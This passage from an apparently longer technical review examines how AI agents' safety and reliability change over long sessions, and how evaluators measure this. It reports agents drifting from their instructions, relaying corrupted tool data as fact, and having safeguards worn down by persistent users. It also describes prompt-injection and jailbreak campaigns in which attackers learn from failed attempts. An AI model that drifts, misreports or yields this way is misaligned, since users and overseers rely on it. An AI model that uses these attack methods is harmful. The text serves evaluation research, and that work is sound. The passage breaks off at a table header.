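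Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used planted errors to explain why models fail at long but trivial tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The score for a turn depended only on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so a drop in accuracy meant that the model was making new errors, not just carrying old ones forward.

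To find the reason for the drop, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that had a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell for both small and large models. The researchers call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

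Asking the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier history reduced it. So the same model may have a different hazard in a harness that trims or summarises old steps than in one that keeps them all.

Self-conditioning can't explain every rising hazard. If the failure is the first error of any kind, runs still at risk contain no earlier errors for the model to condition on. The effect matters when the failure is a particular event, such as leaking a password, that other kinds of error may precede.

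### Reasoning models

The Qwen3 models in the same study did not self-condition when they reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may direct these models towards getting the task right instead of continuing the text. They also suggest that the models may have worked out each turn afresh, because the harness removed the reasoning from earlier turns.

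Later work suggests that reasoning reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages in the simulation urged them to favour low-emission companies. GPT-4o mini drifted from its instructions, but newer models running on their own barely drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then gave the newer models the full history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for 10 more steps.

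Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both without reasoning, mostly kept drifting. The reasoning models did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the right goal but then failed to pursue it properly. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the right goal within 10 steps.

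This effect is slightly different because a new model inherited a portfolio of the wrong shares as well as a misleading record, and the measure of drift counted the shares it still held. Some models invested all their new money correctly but didn't sell the old holdings. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, but these models failed to repair an old error rather than making a new one of the same kind. All the histories in this experiment also came from a single run of GPT-4o mini, so the results may depend on details of that run.

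A clean 30-step test did not predict how these models would behave after taking over from a weaker one, so a company that passes work between models should include such handovers in its tests.

### A wrong number that stays wrong

Contamination can also persist without causing any new errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records with reasoning switched off. For each record it wrote a running count, then either converted a code to capitals and added two numbers or reported that it had seen the code before. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either of two machines.

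In a follow-up experiment, Serval changed one count in the model's own history, at around step 100, to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later, because the model had added one correctly each time. The planted error led to a failure at every later step if a failure is a wrong line, but to none if a failure is a wrong update, which is how Sinha and colleagues scored their task.

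When a reminder of the true count came before every later record, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps. But a block of irrelevant text before each record caused errors in the count in all 20 runs on both machines, so text in the context doesn't have to be false to cause errors.

Over 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs. When the model also received a correct reminder at every step, the count never went wrong. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. After it, the count stayed correct for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but went wrong again in 4 of those 8. The reminders came from a program that had the correct count, and a deployed agent would need an equally trustworthy source. The study covers only one small model on one artificial task.

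The ledger also provides an example of a hazard that rises without self-conditioning. Errors in recognising repeated codes became more common after step 200, even when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. On one machine, the rate among those steps rose from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385, though five errors is a small number. The task itself had become harder, because codes that had first appeared 150 or 300 records earlier could only come up late in the run.

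Serval's original scoring gave each line a single label, and a wrong count took priority over a wrong sum. Once a count had gone wrong, the scoring left out arithmetic mistakes on later lines, which made the model's arithmetic look better than it was. After an outside review, Serval scored each component separately. A safety test that records only the most serious failure at each step can miss other failures in the same way.

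### Corrupted tool data

An agent can also get false information from its tools. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed 23-turn conversations between 10 investors and a financial adviser, using seven models as the adviser. Each conversation ran once with accurate market data and once with data that made risky shares look safe. A turn counted as a violation if the agent recommended at least one share too risky for the investor.

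With corrupted data, violations occurred in 65% to 93% of turns, depending on the model. The first violation came at turn 1 in 69 of the 70 conversations, so a single-turn test would have detected violations in nearly all of them. Only one conversation remained for estimating the hazard of a first violation after turn 1.

Not all of these violations were due to the corruption. Agents with accurate data also broke the rule in 46% to 78% of turns, partly because there were only 10 shares to choose from and one bad choice was enough to break it. The increase in severity is better evidence that the corruption had an effect. When the data were corrupted, every model recommended shares that exceeded the investor's limit by more, on average.

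The violations continued to the last turn, but repeated exposure to corrupted data would produce this pattern even if no early error carried over. The data were corrupted again every turn, and each turn began with a fresh context apart from a short memory of the investor's profile and the latest recommendations. *AgentDrift* attributes most of the violations to the current turn's data, and a later version of the paper, *Sell Me This Stock*, reports that corrupting only the current turn's data still produced 95% of them. That percentage would have been high anyway, though, because the clean runs had many violations too.

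The evidence that corrupted memory did harm is weak. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, corrupted memory alone changed the recommendations by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the models that Wu and colleagues ran through commercial services, including Claude, two clean runs of the same conversation differed by 0.17 to 0.23, so the 0.19 change may be noise. One conversation shows how carry-over could work. The agent recommended risky shares to a cautious investor, then took its own recommendations as a sign that the investor accepted moderate risk, and changed the investor's profile at turn 3. By turn 12 the risk level in the profile was "high", while in the clean run it had only reached "moderate".

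Agents rarely questioned the data. Claude noticed something odd in about 5 of 230 turns and used the figures anyway. Studies of other tasks found similar behaviour. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), corrupted results cut the success rate on 118 data-analysis tasks by 26 to 39 percentage points. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that none of 14 models consistently resisted false results from a web search, another model or a program. It also found that an agent could express doubt about a result and still report it as the answer.

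A tester could measure carry-over properly by corrupting the data at one randomly chosen turn and keeping it accurate at all the others. If violations were then more common over the following turns than in conversations with no corrupted data, the error could only have reached those turns through the memory.

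## Testing the same threat early and late in a session

An experimenter who can plant an error at a chosen step can also place the same dangerous request early or late in a session and test whether the model handles it differently. The evidence so far is mixed. In one 2026 study, agents became safer after a series of ordinary tasks, but in another, chatbots became much less safe as a hostile user kept pressing them.

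### Placing a threat at a chosen depth

A *threat*, in these tests, is a request or situation in which a safe model should refuse or hold back. *Depth* is how much interaction comes before it. To measure the effect of depth, a tester should:

1. fix the wording of each threat, and the tools and data the agent has when it arrives;
2. write a pool of tasks or messages that can come first;
3. pick a depth at random for each run and fill it with items drawn at random from the pool, or run every threat at every depth;
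4. score only how the model responds to the threat.

Because the threats are the same at each depth, the tester can compare them one by one. Suppose a model fails on 160 of 400 threats at the start of a session and on 120 of the same 400 after 20 tasks, so its failure rate falls by 10 percentage points. If 90 threats caused a failure only at the start and 50 only after the tasks, the standard error of the difference is

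√(90 + 50 − (90 − 50)²/400) / 400 = 2.9 points

and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 16 points. Threats that share a scenario may rise and fall together, so it is safer to cluster by scenario. With five threats per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows to 3.4 points.

Some runs will go wrong before the threat arrives, perhaps because the agent crashes on its ninth task. The tester should count these runs under their assigned depth and report them as a separate outcome. Dropping them would mean comparing all the runs at depth 0 with only the more reliable ones at depth 20.

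### Why logs of late steps are not enough

Comparing failure rates early and late in a deployed agent's logged sessions would be easier, but the risk could seem to fall simply because the sessions that last are not a random sample of all sessions.

The requests differ too. The chance of a failure at a given step is

P(threat arrives) × P(failure | threat arrives)

and only the second factor describes the model. Suppose 1% of first requests are dangerous and the agent mishandles half of them, while 4% of twentieth requests are dangerous and it mishandles a quarter. Its failure rate per request doubles from 0.5% to 1%, even though it has become half as likely to fail when a threat arrives. Late threats may also be harder to recognise, since somebody who asks for help with fraud after 19 innocent requests may phrase it more carefully. A company needs the product of the two factors to forecast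 incidents, but the product can't show whether long sessions weaken the model's safeguards.

### Agents that are least safe at the start

In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) built a benchmark called SODA (Safety Over Depth for Agents) that controls depth in this way. It has 16 simulated environments, such as a bank account, an email system and a hospital's records. Each environment has five scenarios, each with five threats and 20 ordinary tasks, for 400 threats in all. In the hospital environment, an ordinary task might be to look up a patient's lab results, while one threat is a request to delete a cancer diagnosis as part of an insurance fraud.

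The agent completed 0, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 ordinary tasks from the same scenario, using working tools, and then received the threat. Claude Opus 4.6 judged from the full record whether the agent had performed or intended a harmful action. Sun and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and repeated everything three times. The table gives the percentage of threats that each model handled safely for five of these eight task counts.

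| Model | No tasks first | 1 task | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7 | 38.8 | 55.1 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6 | 46.2 | 53.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 45.6 | 57.6 | 67.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1 | 62.2 | 74.8 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 65.7 | 67.4 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.8 | 67.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 82.9 | 87.7 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 91.8 |

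All seven models were safer after 20 tasks than at the start, though some had small declines along the way. The researchers call this the *cold-start safety gap*. Llama-3.1-8B made nearly two thirds of its improvement after a single task, while Qwen3-4B made only about a twentieth. Gemma-4-26B improved by just 9 points because it had little room to improve, but its unsafe responses fell by about half, from 17.1% to 8.2%.

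Most safety benchmarks for agents present the threat first, so they would overstate how often these models fail in the middle of a session. If a fifth of threats came first and the rest came after 20 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B would mishandle 0.2 × 94.3% + 0.8 × 42.2%, or about 53% of them, compared with 94% in a standard test.

An agent could also look safer because it has become worse at using its tools. Sun and colleagues checked this with two tests of ordinary tool use, and average scores across the seven models barely changed after 20 real tasks. The gap also appeared on two other safety benchmarks. Safe responses rose by an average of 23 points on AgentHarm, which has 176 openly harmful tasks, but by only 8 points on Agent Safety Bench, which has 2,000 tasks with subtler threats and uses a different judge model.

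The size of the gap depends heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model. SODA's default prompt only told the agent to be helpful and use its tools when appropriate. Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests narrowed the gap in six of the seven models. In Qwen3.5-9B it nearly disappeared, with about 79% safe responses both early and late. The gap widened for Llama-3.1-8B because the instruction raised its rate of safe responses to only 15% at the start but to 87% after 20 tasks. The paper calls the gap structural because it mostly persisted. That is fair for these models, but a deployed agent may have a much longer prompt, and its gap could be larger or smaller.

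### Which part of the history matters

To find the cause, the researchers replaced parts of the earlier conversation. The next table shows safe responses from four of the models after 20 rounds of each kind of history.

| History before the threat | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 23.6 | 44.1 | 53.1 |
| Real requests, real replies | 57.8 | 61.9 | 72.5 | 67.4 |
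| Real requests, short agreeable replies | 90.5 | 85.8 | 71.2 | 72.1 |
| Real requests, random replies | 91.7 | 79.7 | 85.2 | 75.8 |
| Real requests, empty replies | 49.9 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 59.9 |
| Random requests, real replies | 60.5 | 26.2 | 59.7 | 72.7 |
| Empty requests, real replies | 42.0 | 48.9 | 56.7 | 67.5 |
| Random text on both sides | 70.4 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 77.2 |
| Empty on both sides | 22.0 | 56.7 | 36.1 | 65.3 |

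Sun and colleagues conclude that the requests matter more than the replies. On average across the seven models, adding real requests to an otherwise blank history raised the rate of safe responses by 17 points, while adding real replies raised it by 8. The researchers suggest that ordinary tasks activate an "agent persona" that makes the model more cautious.

That account does not fit every model. Random text on both sides raised Llama-3.1-8B to 70%, higher than real work did, but lowered Qwen3-4B from 44% to 38%. The threats and the judge were the same for both models, so the same kind of history can affect two models in opposite ways.

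The very high safety scores with fake replies are also misleading. When the history shows the assistant repeatedly agreeing to help without using a tool, the model becomes less likely to use tools. It can then score as safe because it isn't calling the tools it would need to do harm, such as transferring stolen money. On one test of ordinary tool use, 20 such replies cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 79% to 50%.

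In another experiment, the history contained harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. After 20 of these exchanges, the models handled 90% to 99% of SODA's threats safely. But on AgentHarm, 20 such exchanges cut Qwen3-30B's safe responses from 63% to 22%, while 20 ordinary tasks raised them to 85%. So even on one benchmark, a longer history can make the same model more or less safe, depending on what the history contains.

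Sun and colleagues recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it meets users. This needs no retraining, but they did not test whether the protection lasts when a user keeps pressuring the agent.

### A user who keeps pushing

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models by having a second copy of each play a user who never gives up on a harmful goal. They used two opening prompts, one seeking specialised medical advice and the other seeking information about building weapons. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply from the tested models as safe or unsafe.

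Depth in this study counts messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. For the short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message, followed all the branches to depth 11, and repeated this with 10 random seeds. For the long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations per model and prompt. The percentages of safe replies were:

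| Model and prompt | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Between two thirds and three quarters of each decline had happened by the sixth reply. A one-turn test would have missed the declines, but six turns would have been enough to observe most of each one.

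These figures include replies after the first unsafe one, so they are not hazards. If Llama-3.2-3B, tested on the weapons prompt, never gives a safe reply after an unsafe one, its share of safe replies is the same as the survival curve. The hazard then averages 9.4% per reply from the second to the sixth and only 0.7% after that, so the first unsafe reply is most likely to come early. In this case, 44% of conversations stay safe throughout. If replies instead fail independently, almost every conversation contains an unsafe reply long before the end. The published percentages fit both cases. Recording the first unsafe reply in each conversation would distinguish between the two, and Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations consider this.

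The study also used only two prompts, so its thousands of conversations give precise results for those two but very little information about other harmful requests. This is why its authors call it a proof of concept. Another weakness is its reliance on a single classifier. If the classifier reads the whole conversation, the hostile messages may lead it to label a harmless reply as unsafe. The paper mentions a comparison with scoring each reply alone but gives no figures for it.

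The study also does not isolate the effect of length. The number of turns, the user's repeated demands and the assistant's concessions all grow together, so part of the decline may be context contamination. Later in the conversations, the classifier rated about half or more of the user's messages as safe while the assistant's replies continued to get worse, so the simulated user did not simply become more extreme. But as Salmani and Lewis point out, an innocent-looking follow-up can still pursue the harmful goal.

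### Long stretches of filler

Researchers can test the effect of length without a hostile user by adding irrelevant text. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded the simplest versions of AgentHarm's tasks with up to 200,000 tokens, and more for one model. With random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about how far. The abstract gives about 10%, while the results section describes a fall by half. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

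A lower refusal rate did not necessarily mean more harm, because the padding also made the agents less capable overall. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 80% to 40%. An agent that has lost track of its task may neither refuse it nor carry it out. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A tester who varies context length should therefore report harmful actions and success on harmless tasks as well as refusals.

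The kind and position of the filler also mattered. For GPT-4.1-nano, fiction and encyclopedia text did less damage than random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks did the most. In both models the researchers compared, filler before the task did less damage than filler after it. So a result measured with 200,000 tokens of one kind of context may not apply to 200,000 tokens of another kind.

### What could explain the conflict

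Both 2026 studies tested Gemma-4-26B. It became 9 points safer after ordinary tasks, but under hostile pressure its rate of safe replies fell by 70 points on one prompt and 64 on the other. The choice of models therefore can't fully explain why the studies found opposite effects.

The most likely explanation is the conversation history. In SODA, the threat was the first harmful request of the session. By the 51st reply in the hostile conversations, the user had pursued the same goal for 50 turns, and the assistant had often already helped. Ordinary work could make a model more cautious even if persistent pressure makes it more likely to comply. In that case, a cap on the number of turns would limit the pressure but also keep agents closer to the cold start, where they are less cautious.

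The studies also differed in other ways. One tested agents with tools and the other tested chatbots. The threat in SODA had the same wording at every depth, while the hostile user's last message varied. The studies also used different judges. A judge that misses more failures late in a run makes a model seem to become safer, while one that raises more false alarms late can make it seem to become less safe. Suppose a model fails on 20% of threats at every depth. If the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 5% of safe replies early and 40% late, it will report a failure rate of 24% early and 52% late.

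### A crossed experiment

To separate these explanations, a tester has to vary the history, depth, model and judge independently. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) does part of this by putting the same small request, word for word, in four positions: on its own, after a larger request that the model is expected to refuse, after a harmless warm-up, and after an expected refusal on a different topic. The main experiment has 60 such requests, with 10 repetitions per condition for each model. The unrelated refusal is a control that shows whether any refusal changes the next answer or only a related one.

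In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) matched the histories even more closely. They froze each task just before the agent acted, then restarted it several times from that saved state. Some restarts kept a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, in the history. Others replaced it with a harmless equivalent and left the rest of the history unchanged. They also varied, in every combination, whether a reminder was neutral or safety-related, whether the task was risky or harmless, and whether the save point was earlier or later. With 192 tasks, this gives 3,072 continuations per agent. A difference between two matched continuations can be attributed to the one element that changed. However, the agents inherited a replayed history instead of producing their own, which could matter because replacing the replies in SODA changed the results.

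The crossed experiment could use five kinds of history:

| History | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| None | How the model behaves at a cold start |
| Ordinary tasks that the agent completes | Whether normal work makes it safer |
| Harmless filler with as many turns and tokens | Whether length is enough |
| Hostile requests with other goals | Whether pressure in general weakens it |
| Hostile requests with the same goal as the threat | Whether persistence on one goal weakens it |

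Using each of the last four at depths of 5 and 20 turns, plus the cold start, gives nine conditions. The tester would run 200 threats in all nine, keeping each threat's final message the same. Each threat would have a harmless twin that needs the same tools, to reveal agents that refuse everything or can no longer do the work. That makes 3,600 runs per model before any repetition. The hostile messages should follow a fixed script, because an attacker who adapts to the replies would give each model a different test. The models should include Gemma-4-26B, to connect the results with both earlier studies, and at least one current leading model.

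*Persistent Personas?* (2025) suggests another conversation history worth adding. It places existing test questions after long dialogues, some about a character the model is playing and others about practical tasks.

Two judge models from different developers should score every run without knowing its condition. Liu, Zheng and colleagues partly did this in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* by removing the system messages, intervention prompts and reasoning from 27 conversations of 12 turns before the judges saw them. For the crossed experiment, the judges should see only the last request and what the model did in response. Some requests are dangerous only in light of earlier messages, so those need a judge that sees the history. People should check whether that judge's accuracy changes as the history gets longer.

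If a quarter of 200 threats have different outcomes in the two conditions, the standard error of the difference in failure rates is about 3.5 points. That is small enough to detect effects as large as those in either study, but not a 5-point change.

If ordinary tasks improve safety more than filler of the same length, their content matters. If both help equally, length or the number of turns may be enough to explain the improvement. A decline only after hostile requests for the same goal would suggest that persistence is the cause, while a decline after any hostile request would suggest that pressure in general is. If the two judges' scores show opposite trends for the same records, the published conflict is at least partly a measurement problem.

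### What developers have reported

Developers have seen safeguards weaken in real conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI stated that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It wrote that ChatGPT might, for example, correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. This matches the direction of Salmani and Lewis's results, although their tests used a scripted adversary rather than a person in distress.

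Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to cause failures, so the figure doesn't estimate reliability in ordinary use. It also reported that the October version of GPT-5 was safer than an earlier version in long conversations seeking instructions for self-harm, and that the newer version's safety held up better as the conversations went on.

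Later figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The post also describes short safety notes that ChatGPT can carry from one conversation to another in rare, high-risk situations. Because of these notes, a new chat may not start at a depth of zero, so a tester has to clear them or record what they contain.

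Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that posed a clear risk to the user, and the older Opus 4.1 to 97.2%. On longer test conversations, the scores were 86% and 56%. Testing only single messages would have missed almost all of the difference between the models. But the long conversations contained different and possibly harder situations, so Opus 4.1's drop from 97.2% to 56% does not measure the effect of conversation length.

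Single-turn and multi-turn scores don't always change in the same way. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds tests in which no single message reveals the user's harmful intent but the whole conversation does, and Astra improved on all of them. The card plots the success of multi-turn jailbreaks against the number of attempts the attacker may make. These plots don't show the turn at which the model gives in, and a model that resists 20 separate attacks may still give in late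 in a single long one.

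## Adversaries that learn from earlier attempts

In the crossed experiment, the hostile messages follow a fixed script, but a real attacker can read each reply and change the next attempt. Each failure may make such an *adaptive adversary* more likely to succeed on the next attempt. Repetition without learning also raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, so a tester needs to know the size of this effect before attributing anything to learning.

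### What repetition alone achieves

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each jailbreak attempt has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that when p = 1%, this chance is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. The paper warns that the formula may not hold if the attacker adapts or if some requests are harder than others.

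Differences between requests can have a very large effect. Suppose a tenth of requests succeed on 10% of attempts and the rest never succeed. The average success rate is 1% per attempt, so the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But 100 attempts would succeed at least once on nearly all of the vulnerable tenth and never on the rest, so the true figure is about 10%.

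If attempts at the same request are independent, differences in the success rate p between requests can only lower the average chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for a given average p, because 1 − (1 − p)^k is a concave function of p. Applying the formula to the average rate therefore gives an upper bound on that chance.

In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) measured how far below the ceiling real agents fall. Their benchmark tests agents that use tools, with a language model playing the hostile user. They ran each combination of scenario and attack up to ten times and counted it as failed if at least one run ended in an unsafe action. The runs were independent, so the attacker learned nothing from one run to the next. The table compares GPT-4o's results with three calculations that start from its 23% single-run failure rate.

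| Runs | Measured | Same risk in every case | Pólya urn | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 35% | 54% | 37% | 35% |
| 5 | 42% | 73% | 43% | 42% |
| 10 | 51% | 93% | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | not measured | 100% | 71% | 55% |

The urn starts with 0.23 red balls and 0.77 black ones, which is equivalent to a risk that varies smoothly from case to case. In the last column, 15% of cases always fail, 40% fail in a fifth of their runs, and 45% never fail. Both mixtures fit the ten runs well, but their forecasts for 100 runs differ by 16 percentage points, so a tester who expects attackers to make 100 attempts has to run many more than ten.

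### Attempts to the first success

The number of attempts an attacker needs is a survival time, measured in attempts instead of steps. If the attacker uses up the attempt budget without success, the request is censored. When every request has the same budget, a curve of success against attempts, like those in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, is one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The hazard at each attempt can be calculated from the curve's increases.

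Many papers instead report the average number of attempts among the attacks that succeeded. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) studies *prompt injection*, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. It tested eight models on 215 scenarios involving business software, with up to five attempts at each. The attacker succeeded in 1,017 cases, after an average of 1.67 attempts. Of these successes, 64.8% came on the first attempt and 82.0% within two.

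These figures may suggest that an attacker needs only one or two attempts. But eight models and 215 scenarios make 1,720 pairs, and the attacker never fully succeeded in 703 of them. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct most of the survival table:

| Attempt | Pairs not yet breached | First successes | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,720 | 659 | 38% |
| 2 | 1,061 | 175 | 16% |
| 3 to 5 | 886 | 183 | about 7% per attempt |

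So the attacker succeeded on the first attempt in 38% of all pairs, not 65%, and within five attempts in 59%. The paper's headline success rates are higher, probably because they include partial successes. If the attacker used all five attempts on the pairs it never succeeded on, it made an average of 3.0 attempts per pair.

The average number of attempts among successful attacks can also fall when a model improves, which makes the model look easier to attack. If a developer blocked every attack that succeeded on attempts 3 to 5, the number of breached pairs would fall from 1,017 to 834, and the average would fall from 1.67 attempts to 1.21.

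The high success rate on the first attempt is partly due to how Dingeto and Leeney chose the scenarios. They started with 1,731 candidates and kept only those where an attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had at least partly succeeded during development. They therefore treat their success rates as upper bounds and put more weight on the ranking of the models.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, report the same kind of average for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Their attacking system, SIR, had up to ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, as did MUZZLE, an earlier system they adapted for comparison. An attempt succeeded only if the agent achieved the attacker's aim and completed the user's task in the same run. The last column below includes the tasks on which all ten attempts failed, counting ten attempts for each.

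| Target and attacker | Tasks breached | Mean attempts, breached tasks | Mean attempts, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SIR | 27 of 50 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, MUZZLE | 7 of 50 | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SIR | 12 of 50 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, MUZZLE | 4 of 50 | 6.3 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, SIR | 14 of 50 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, MUZZLE | 3 of 50 | 4.3 | 9.7 |

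Xiong and colleagues conclude that SIR succeeds roughly twice as fast. That is true of the breached tasks, but each system breached a different set, and MUZZLE's averages for Opus 4.8 and Gemini are based on four and three successes. SIR is still the stronger attacker when all the tasks are included. However, the figure of 3.2 attempts describes Opus 4.8 poorly, because the model resisted ten attempts on 38 of the 50 tasks.

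### Separating learning from repetition

The hazard in *AgentRedBench* falls from 38% to about 7%, but selection could produce that fall even if the attacker was learning, because the easiest scenarios fall first. To measure learning, a tester has to give different attackers the same number of attempts at the same tasks:

- **Replay:** the attacker repeats its first attempt word for word.
- **Fresh attempts:** the attacker writes a new attempt each time without seeing any results.
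- **Adaptive attempts:** the attacker sees what happened before writing the next attempt.

Replays can succeed because the target's output is partly random. Fresh attempts add variety, and adaptive attempts add learning.

Dingeto and Leeney compared replay with adaptive attempts on 96 scenarios. A single attempt succeeded in 55.2% of them, three identical attempts in 68.8%, and three adaptive attempts in 77.1%. Repetition added 13.6 percentage points and adaptation another 8.3, but the 95% interval for the gain from adaptation runs from −4 to 21. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size would require about 450 scenarios. Even a clear gain would not prove that the adversary learned from earlier attempts, because the adaptive attempts also differed from one another and the study did not test new attempts made without information from earlier ones.

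Xiong and colleagues compare up to ten attempts by SIR with a single use of a fixed, handwritten attack, which succeeded on 4% of tasks against Opus 4.8. They argue that extra attempts would not explain the gap in success rates because repeating a fixed attack reproduces the same text. But the same text can fail once and succeed later, as it did in the *AgentRedBench* replays.

The other comparison is much better because it gives both versions of SIR, with and without feedback, up to ten varied attempts. Feedback raised the number of breached tasks from 17 to 27 for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 12 for Opus 4.8, and from 4 to 14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both versions were allowed the same number of attempts, so learning is the most likely explanation.

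Much of that learning passed from one task to another. SIR averaged 1.2 attempts over the 27 tasks it breached, so it breached at least 21 of them on the first attempt, before it had any feedback about that task. Without feedback, it breached only 17 in up to ten attempts. SIR probably did better with feedback because it keeps a shared list of lessons from failed attempts, which it uses on later tasks.

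Xiong and colleagues froze SIR's list of lessons and gave it one attempt at each of 50 new tasks. With the lessons, successes rose from 14 to 24 for Opus 4.6, from 6 to 10 for Opus 4.8, and from 3 to 13 for Gemini. Extra attempts can't explain these gains, because SIR had only one per task. But the new tasks came from the same benchmark and the attacks came through the same forum, so the lessons may not carry over to other settings.

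Because the tasks share lessons, the original 50 are also not exchangeable. A task attacked late in the campaign faces a more experienced attacker than one attacked early, and an informative failure on the first task can affect all the others. The usual error bar for 50 independent tasks doesn't account for this. The whole campaign is one trial, like the expert's hundred prompts in Kaur's example, so to estimate the error a tester would have to restart it several times with an empty list and a new task order. Xiong and colleagues estimate about $250 per round of 50 tasks against Opus 4.8, so ten campaigns of up to ten rounds would cost at most about $25,000.

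### Thirteen models in *BLINDSPOT*

An attacker can also learn within a single conversation. *BLINDSPOT* tests this with 22 families of attack across 35 scenarios in areas such as finance and software operations. Runs average 14.7 turns. A run counts as unsafe if the agent performs, enables or causes an action that the scenario's rules prohibit. Asif and colleagues decide this mainly from records of what the agent's tools did, and language models and people judge the less clear cases.

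The table gives the percentage of hostile runs that ended in an unsafe action under different turn limits. In the "blind attacker" column, the attacker could not see the agent's replies. The last column gives the share of cases with at least one unsafe result in ten runs.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full run | Full run, blind attacker | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
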